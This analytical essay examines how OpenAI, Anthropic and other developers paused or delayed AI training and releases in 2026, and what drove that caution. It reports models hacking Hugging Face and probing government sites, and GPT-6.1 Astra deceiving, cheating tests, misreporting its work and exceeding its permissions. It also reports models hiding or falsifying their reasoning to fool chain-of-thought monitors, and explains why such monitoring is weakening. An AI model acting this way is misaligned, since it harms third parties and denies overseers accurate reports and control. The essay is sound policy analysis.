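OpenAI's concessions in 2026 mostly affected training and internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on July 20, describes the first, a small one. A few staff were trying out a model built for long tasks, and it failed in new ways that pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

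Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI, whose model had attacked Hugging Face, reacted most strongly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out what it did:

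- It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that let them run code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, and then reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
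- It applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra. On August 18 many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts estimated that the computing power for investigating the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than 0.3% of the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in its autumn 2024 funding round. The delays to research probably cost far more, but outsiders can't calculate how much. The 20% overhead for monitoring applies only to the models it covers. If those models used a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, the overhead would be about 5% of the total. OpenAI's customer products and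 other research continued throughout.

The length of the slowdown is also hard to check. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace. Mia Glaese, who led safety at OpenAI, said things were still very far from normal. Yet ten days after the announcement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. The slowdown may have been hard on OpenAI's researchers, but it didn't keep Astra from customers for long. OpenAI released it in September as GPT-6 Astra, followed by two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed".

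Anthropic did less than OpenAI that summer. *Axios* (2026), Report's summary of reporting by Axios, says that in August Anthropic temporarily stopped some of its hacking tests and some high-risk training environments after its models had taken unauthorised actions. It resumed most of the training after improving its monitoring and isolation. Four days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a bit of a "script flip", since OpenAI was now the company slowing down. The companies may have responded differently only because their incidents differed in severity. Amodei described Anthropic's as similar to the Hugging Face attack but less serious.

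On September 25 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, a few hours after disclosing that it was reviewing more cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that this was the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI set no date for resuming, but said it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also said it expected to have to pause again.

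The September incidents did not appear to have exposed any nonpublic information, and Altman said the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event OpenAI had seen. OpenAI therefore stopped training in September over milder events than the serious attack that had made it stop in July. This is fairly good evidence that the company had become more willing to stop, although by then it was also under much more political pressure. Another Astra model was on the market by November, so the pause probably lasted weeks, not months, unless OpenAI had finished training that model beforehand.

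### A cancelled model and its successor

News broke on September 28 that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October. The model gave up on hard tasks less often than GPT-6 Astra. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not meet the company's standard for staying within its task and permissions, or for telling users clearly what work it had done. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model also behaved deceptively more often in tests than GPT-6 Astra, and it tried to use outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

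This was a real sacrifice because, Gangwar reports, people expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, which is what business customers want from an agent. OpenAI also did better than in April 2025, when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users and later withdrew it. This time it found the fault before release and acted on it.

Still, commercial reasons could easily explain the cancellation without any concern about catastrophe. A business can't rely on an agent that misreports its own work, so OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing GPT-6.1. It was also already selling a very strong model that was only a few weeks old. OpenAI then had GPT-6.2 Astra available by November, so customers waited perhaps an extra month or two. The delay improved safety to the extent that GPT-6.2 keeps to its permissions and reports its work more honestly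 than GPT-6.1 did. Otherwise, it only postponed much the same risk.

### Anthropic delays a training run

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, letting in outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this would let others check what the company did but would not slow it down. Every step that would have slowed Anthropic depended on rivals or governments.

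That changed within weeks. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on October 26, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Amodei wrote in a second essay on November 30 that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He also said the delay might last longer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

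Anthropic also moved staff to safety work. Dozens of technical employees had already gone to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. The company was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The transfers may be the most convincing part of the package, because each one moves a person from making models more capable to making them safer. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post also stressed the transfers, and argued that people who discussed only the six weeks were overlooking other sacrifices.

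The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models to customers and inside the company had led to "costly delays". The cost is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading, so it had new products to sell when it announced the pause. Its share price rose that day.

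Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. It can use the model immediately for safety, security and alignment research. The wait is meant to slow down the loop in which each model helps build a better one. The rule relies on Anthropic to decide which research counts as safety research, and the distinction is often blurred. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

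Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic could tell whether it had delayed the training run. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the run begin in January, and the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models. It would then have spent the next weeks refining them anyway, and could call that a pause.

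The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement to investors can lead to lawsuits. Even Tech Trenches accepts for that reason that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus also listed the delay among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Another commenter argued that faking the delay after such a public statement would be very risky, because an employee would probably expose it. That is plausible, particularly at a company where senior researchers have publicly agreed with a critic who had just resigned. But neither the risk of lawsuits nor the risk of exposure shows how much work stopped.

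### How much time does six weeks buy?

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in the model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

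The figure is so low because pretraining is only one part of development. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments, improving their methods and using existing models to speed up their work, then apply what they learn to the run that starts in January. Amodei accepts part of this reasoning. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, he wrote in a footnote to his essay that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate of two or three days. Amodei may be thinking of when Anthropic's next model will be ready, whereas the forecasters are estimating when AI will reach particular levels of ability.

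The same group expects the 14-day wait to matter more. If Anthropic kept it up for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the group's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Such a short wait can add up because it applies to each new frontier model, while the pretraining delay happens only once. The total delay is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A 60-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay superintelligence by about four months.

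All these results depend on assumptions about how quickly AI can speed up its own development, and nobody has been able to test those assumptions. The comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days, and it suggests that the measure with more news coverage matters less.

Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is another reason to think the concession is small. At that pace, an improvement that used to take 12 months takes six, so safety researchers have six months less to prepare for it. A six-week delay would restore a quarter of that time if all progress stopped during it, and less if other research continued.

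The same estimate also makes the delay look like a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic, because six weeks at the new pace brings as much progress as 12 weeks did a year earlier. Amodei defends six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it by stopping completely for six weeks.

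Amodei and the forecasters could both be right, because he is measuring what Anthropic gives up relative to its rivals, while they are measuring how much extra time everyone has before AI becomes very dangerous. When rivals are close, a company can make a painful sacrifice that gives the world almost no extra time. The delay is quite good evidence that Anthropic is willing to give something up, but it offers weak protection and is far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that even an extra year or two would not be enough, and that making the risk very small would take many years.

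Amodei's comparison may also overstate the sacrifice. The commenter who stressed the staff transfers thought that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it down by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic's position against its main rival hardly changed. Anthropic may have lost less ground to Chinese developers than it appears, because they have less to copy when an American company holds back a release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

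The same commenter suggested why Anthropic did not go further. Suppose the company believes AI has an 80% chance of going well if it develops the technology quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, even though the company thinks its own work is very dangerous. It can accept a delay that uses up part of its lead, as six weeks would, but not one that puts a rival in front. Concessions of this kind will therefore stay small for as long as the leads do, however dangerous the models look.

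Mowshowitz quotes a broader claim from the same essay, that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. The record supports him. Anthropic held Mythos back for months in the spring, but in August it resumed most of its paused training after strengthening its controls. It also released three strong models in the ten weeks after it called for a slower pace.

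### The developers that kept going

The incidents of 2026 are a rough natural experiment because four developers disclosed the same general kind of problem within about two months. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training, while Google and Meta announced nothing similar.

Google's case happened in May, but KTVU reported that the company disclosed it only on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. Hassabis supported Amodei's call for a slower pace that month, but Google did not publicly delay a model or a training run. Google had been more cautious before ChatGPT, when it kept its LaMDA chatbot from the general public, partly because it worried that mistakes would damage its reputation. It abandoned that caution within months of ChatGPT's launch, when waiting would have hurt its business much more.

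Meta disclosed its incident on August 5 and blamed a configuration error during a test. Two weeks later, when OpenAI announced its slowdown, Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Meta's conduct fits the race models' prediction that companies that are behind have more to gain from a rival's pause.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed Amodei's call. But he said that research itself was unlikely to slow down, though companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Most past restraint, including Anthropic's with Mythos, has meant withholding releases rather than slowing research. Musk's statement did not commit xAI to doing the same, and xAI did not announce that it was withholding anything.

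No leading Chinese developer announced a comparable delay either. Chinese developers have less reason to delay, since they trail the American companies and rarely have the most dangerous model. Alberto reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", so a Chinese company that joined in would have gone against its own government.

A developer could have delayed a model without telling anyone, and Google has less need to advertise its caution than a company about to sell shares. But the two companies known to have given up the most speed also had the strongest models, so they saw the danger first and had the most room to slow down. This partly supports the argument that leaders can wait until late in the race to be careful. It also means the followers caught up somewhat whenever the leaders paused.

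### Before an incident, or after one

Caution matters most before anything has gone wrong, because the first serious failure of a powerful enough model might be irreversible. Sorting the cases by what prompted them shows how often companies acted before a failure.

| Date | Company | Held back | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-2 | Forecast of misuse |
| Summer 2022 | Anthropic | Release of the first Claude | Fear of starting a race |
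| February 2025 | Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Staff warning |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Abilities seen in tests |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Staff access to a long-running model | Failures in internal use |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI | Training and research | Incident |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Some tests and training | Incidents |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation | Incidents |
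| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour seen in tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining and general release | Stricter internal standard |

When companies acted before an incident, they nearly always withheld a finished model from the public. They generally stopped training only after something had gone wrong. Withholding a release protects people from misuse by customers, but not from a model that causes harm while its developer is training or evaluating it. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

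There are two exceptions. OpenAI kept many Astra workloads on hold in August partly because of the attack and partly because preliminary tests suggested a Critical level of hacking ability. Anthropic's delay in November is a clearer exception because the company postponed a training run before the model existed. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, which is probably true of that particular decision. But he had written in September that the Hugging Face attack helped convince him that the industry had to slow down, and Anthropic's own models had caused incidents that summer. So although the delay was a precaution about the next model, it was also a reaction to what earlier models had done.

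The delays have not become longer as the models have become more dangerous. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2, which could at worst write spam, but paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after a model had attacked another company. However, companies now give up more when they delay. In 2019 OpenAI had no customers for GPT-2 and no close rival, whereas in 2026 a developer could lose a large part of its lead in a few weeks.

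## What makes companies cautious when they are?

OpenAI and Anthropic could have had several reasons for holding back training in 2026. Their leaders may have changed their minds after seeing what their own models did. Staff, governments or the threat of lawsuits may have pressured them to hold back. Caution may also have become good for business. Knowing which reasons mattered helps predict how long the caution will last. A chief executive who fears the next model will probably still fear it after the news coverage fades, but one who is trying to please investors may become less cautious when investors want something else.

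### What the leaders saw

If leaders changed their minds because of their own models, the companies with the strongest models should have become careful first and concentrated on problems they had seen themselves. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes one such problem at OpenAI. The company checks how its models behave mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works on a task. OpenAI rewards a model for getting the right result but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. Training then gives the model no direct reason to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, so monitors have a chance of finding them there.

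Pachocki gave three reasons why monitoring models' reasoning works less well than it used to. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning. He expected doubts about monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards.

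A company gains little by announcing that its main safety tool is getting worse, so the essay is fairly good evidence of real concern. It is weaker evidence that Pachocki changed his mind, because he was already afraid and now seems to think the danger is closer. He recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people, and he was already wondering how to alert others.

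Altman moved further on November 30, when he called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. In the post, which NDTV Profit reproduces, he wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", and that he loved technological acceleration but loved people more. He gave up little by posting this, but it went against what he was known for.

In his September essay, Amodei also explained why he hadn't wanted a slowdown earlier. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every frontier developer to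 act as if the attack had been its own.

Seeing the danger may be necessary for this kind of caution, but Google's example shows that it isn't sufficient. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", which was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. According to Freedom Bunker, Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Its leaders had seen much the same acceleration as Amodei, and Gemini had broken into three companies during a test, yet Google announced no delay.

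### What the staff wanted

Employees can explain the caution only if companies made concessions after their staff complained, and those concessions resembled what the staff asked for. Many employees certainly did complain. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after Coxon's post.

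The most detailed evidence of dissent came on November 24, when Axios published a report based on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They described unreleased models that were difficult, and at times impossible, to control in internal tests. They blamed two technical problems:

- Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat, including by getting around its safeguards.
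- Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

According to Daily Sabah's summary, staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the control problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

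OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also pointed to a training run it had delayed. In these reports, neither company disputed that the models were hard to control.

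The sources were anonymous and Axios chose whom to quote, so we can't tell from the report how common these views were. They closely match what Pachocki had written under his own name eleven weeks earlier. The report can't have caused Anthropic's delay, which the company had already disclosed to investors in October, although the same employees may have argued for the delay privately.

Staff pressure is hard to separate from a change of mind among executives, who see the same models as their researchers and talk to them. In the Axios report, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), several employees said their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which suggests the leaders were less alarmed than their researchers. The companies also conceded much less than the boldest employees wanted, a six-week delay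 rather than an end to new training. Staff probably made their leaders act sooner and more openly than the leaders would have alone. Staff pressure isn't needed to explain OpenAI's first pauses, though, because they followed directly from the attack on Hugging Face.

### What governments did

Outside pressure should make every company that faces it more cautious, mostly where officials and judges can see. While Anthropic was keeping Mythos, one of its most powerful models, from general sale, it wanted to let more companies use the model to find flaws in their software, but the White House refused. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had the legal authority to block this. Anthropic complied anyway, so part of the restraint on Mythos was the government's choice.

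On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, reports that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the flaw was narrow and did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous models.

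Most other federal pressure was voluntary or weak. A June executive order asked companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. CBS News reported that the review standards were secret and that companies didn't have to say whether they had taken part. The agency that does the testing, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said that by November the agency had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

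On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page agreement calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, as the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* points out. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a passage saying it may later "make sense to codify these steps". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's controls could make development safer, but they don't require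 anyone to slow down.

Bills in Congress went further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House, would create licensed private auditors, according to the text from Rep. Trahan's office. Developers would have 72 hours to report that they had lost control of a model, even if it had harmed nobody. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, the reporting rule would probably cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, though the government could still act only on large events. The Great American AI Act would also set up licensed auditors and would authorise $100 million a year for the testing centre, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

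The prospect of such laws and the fear of lawsuits give companies a reason to improve their safety practices early. But the same administration was urging all of them to go faster, and a company that only wanted to please it would not have delayed a training run. Outside pressure explains some of the withheld releases and probably much of the disclosure. It explains the training pauses poorly, especially since Google and Meta faced the same government and announced no pauses.

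### What caution is worth

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on November 30, the day it announced a six-week delay in training its latest AI model (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That looks like a very large reward for a six-week wait. If caution is mainly a business strategy, companies should be careful where caution costs them little and is visible.

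The rise had several other causes. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic at that day's close, and funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches notes that the price was up about 7% in the morning, or roughly $6.40 of the day's $14.57 gain, so more than half of the rise came later, closer to when the funds had to buy. IBTimes UK reported that the shares had fallen below their initial offering price before the market opened on November 24, so some of the gain may have been a recovery.

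Investors had been able to read about the delay since October. Amodei's essay also contained good commercial news. He wrote that Claude had helped Anthropic replace software it used to buy from outside suppliers, and shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Some investors evidently read the essay for information about Claude's abilities.

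Tech Trenches concluded only that the market had not treated six weeks as a cost. Even that is slightly too confident, since forced buying could have hidden a loss, so the share price can't be used to determine whether caution is profitable.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November* reports that existing shareholders did not expect slower releases to hurt near-term earnings, because demand for Anthropic's current models was so strong. Venture investors added that clear safety policies would protect a listed company from legal and regulatory trouble. Investors' tolerance for some caution made it easier for Anthropic to be cautious, but that tolerance depended on products that were already selling and might not last if a rival had better ones.

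Caution could also benefit a company by keeping rivals out. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If all the companies agree to slow down and keep their current order, the leader gains the most. But the rules Anthropic proposed in June would have spared most newcomers. According to Quartz (2026), they covered only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. This weakens the complaint that the rules unfairly shut out rivals, but it also means a well-funded start-up like Recursive Superintelligence could work on self-improving AI without being covered.

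Anthropic probably did expect to benefit from its reputation for care. But a company that only wanted publicity could have sought it without changing its training schedule, and OpenAI had no public share price to support when it stopped training in July.

### Why both companies want common limits

Fear of their own models best explains when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and what they tried to fix, but not why they slowed by weeks rather than years. The usual explanation, as in the race models, is that a company that slows down alone falls behind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman complained that they had to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed similar standards. They said their September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Brockman also said that OpenAI had paused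 a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

Amodei drew the same lesson but wanted a law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that he thought only legislation could ensure everyone complied. His essay and OpenAI's came out within hours of each other.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, before letting staff use it and before releasing it. A government agency or government-licensed private testers would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.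 The authorities could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

This was much stronger than Amodei's June proposal because it also covered training and internal use, where most of the summer's incidents had happened. The June proposal would have let the government block only a model's release.

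OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

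To calculate perplexity, researchers look at the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. They take the geometric mean of these probabilities and divide 1 by it. Suppose a text has two words to predict, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Stronger models have lower perplexity. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.)

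Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that a developer can track throughout pretraining. But Pachocki, who presented the idea on November 22, admitted that it is hard to compare across companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. A limit based mainly on perplexity would restrict pretraining much more than reinforcement learning, which Axios' sources blamed for teaching models to cheat. OpenAI therefore wants to use other tests too, but hasn't decided which ones.

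| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the limit | Abilities that outrun safety and security | Capability thresholds, measured partly by perplexity |
| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days | No fixed wait |
| Who tests | A government agency or licensed testers | Not stated |
| Who can stop a company | The government | Not stated |
| Left open | Exact thresholds, and how to keep the agency competent and fair | Where the first threshold lies, who checks it, and what happens to a company that ignores it |

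Pachocki had gone further than his colleagues in September, when he wanted "widely mandated safety bars" for continued development and said that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. The November statement named no enforcer. OpenAI was reluctant to give outsiders a veto even before November. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the evaluator in a plan OpenAI published in June could not block a release, whereas the government could under Anthropic's plan. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, also accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits. The one real advantage of a voluntary agreement is speed. Altman said in September that companies shouldn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting, according to Exame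 (2026).

Under competition law, rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that, for this reason, some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support. By November, lawyers were advising developers on how to limit this risk (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*).

The weak point in Amodei's plan is the regulator. The existing testing centre is far too small for the job, and it now reports informally to the White House. Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who accused Amodei of shutting out newcomers, also complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei had asked in June for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the Commerce Department's order two days later shows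 how hard this would be to guarantee. Mowshowitz, who supports the principles, doubts that audits would have much force, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little.

### The case for carrying on

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He thought that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". Trump, who takes a similar view, told the executives at the signing of the accord that there would probably be no second place.

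Bessent's argument is strong against a long pause by American companies alone, but much weaker against the delays proposed for the near future. If Chinese developers are about six months behind, as ChinaTalk estimated, American companies could stop completely for six weeks and still be ahead. The 60 to 90 day wait would not stop them completely, since they could keep using older models for research. The argument also assumes that the country that builds the strongest AI will control it, which the researchers in the Axios report doubted.

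Amodei agrees with Bessent that authoritarian states must not reach AGI first, and opposes a pause partly for that reason. The chip restrictions he wants would make a slowdown safer for the United States but harder to negotiate with China. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in technology. The two countries have agreed on a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

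Pachocki himself raised a different objection. He thought the best reason to keep building smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI, for example by repairing important software before attackers could exploit it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this circular, because the remedy for powerful AI is then more powerful AI. The circularity doesn't defeat the argument, since defenders do need good tools. But existing models can already do much of this work, and using them more widely for defence does not require a faster race to the next one.

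Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes slowing releases but not research, much as drug companies can experiment freely in the laboratory but must test a medicine before selling it. This would cost less and would protect the public from badly tested products. But it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents, unlike a dangerous drug, left the laboratory by themselves.

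### If a rival refuses

OpenAI and Anthropic have both already stayed cautious when some rivals refused to slow down. OpenAI slowed down in August while Meta was speeding up. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after Google released the last of its four new models. Anthropic's position had also become firmer. According to Tech Trenches, its first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, but the November delay did not depend on anyone else.

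These were easy tests, because the delays were short and neither company expected to fall far behind. It would be harder to keep waiting if a rival refused to slow down and took a clear lead. Leaders who fear their own models would still have a reason to wait, but they would also fear the rival's model and might conclude that the world would be safer if they caught up. Employees could reach the same conclusion, as Coxon said many at Anthropic already had. Investors who accepted a delay while sales were growing would probably be less patient once customers began to leave.

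OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival. But Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Neither said what evidence would be enough for his company to do this.

A law would change this for American companies, because a rival that refused to slow down would be breaking it. But the law would not bind developers in China, so a government that shared Bessent's fears could still suspend the limits as soon as a Chinese model came close.
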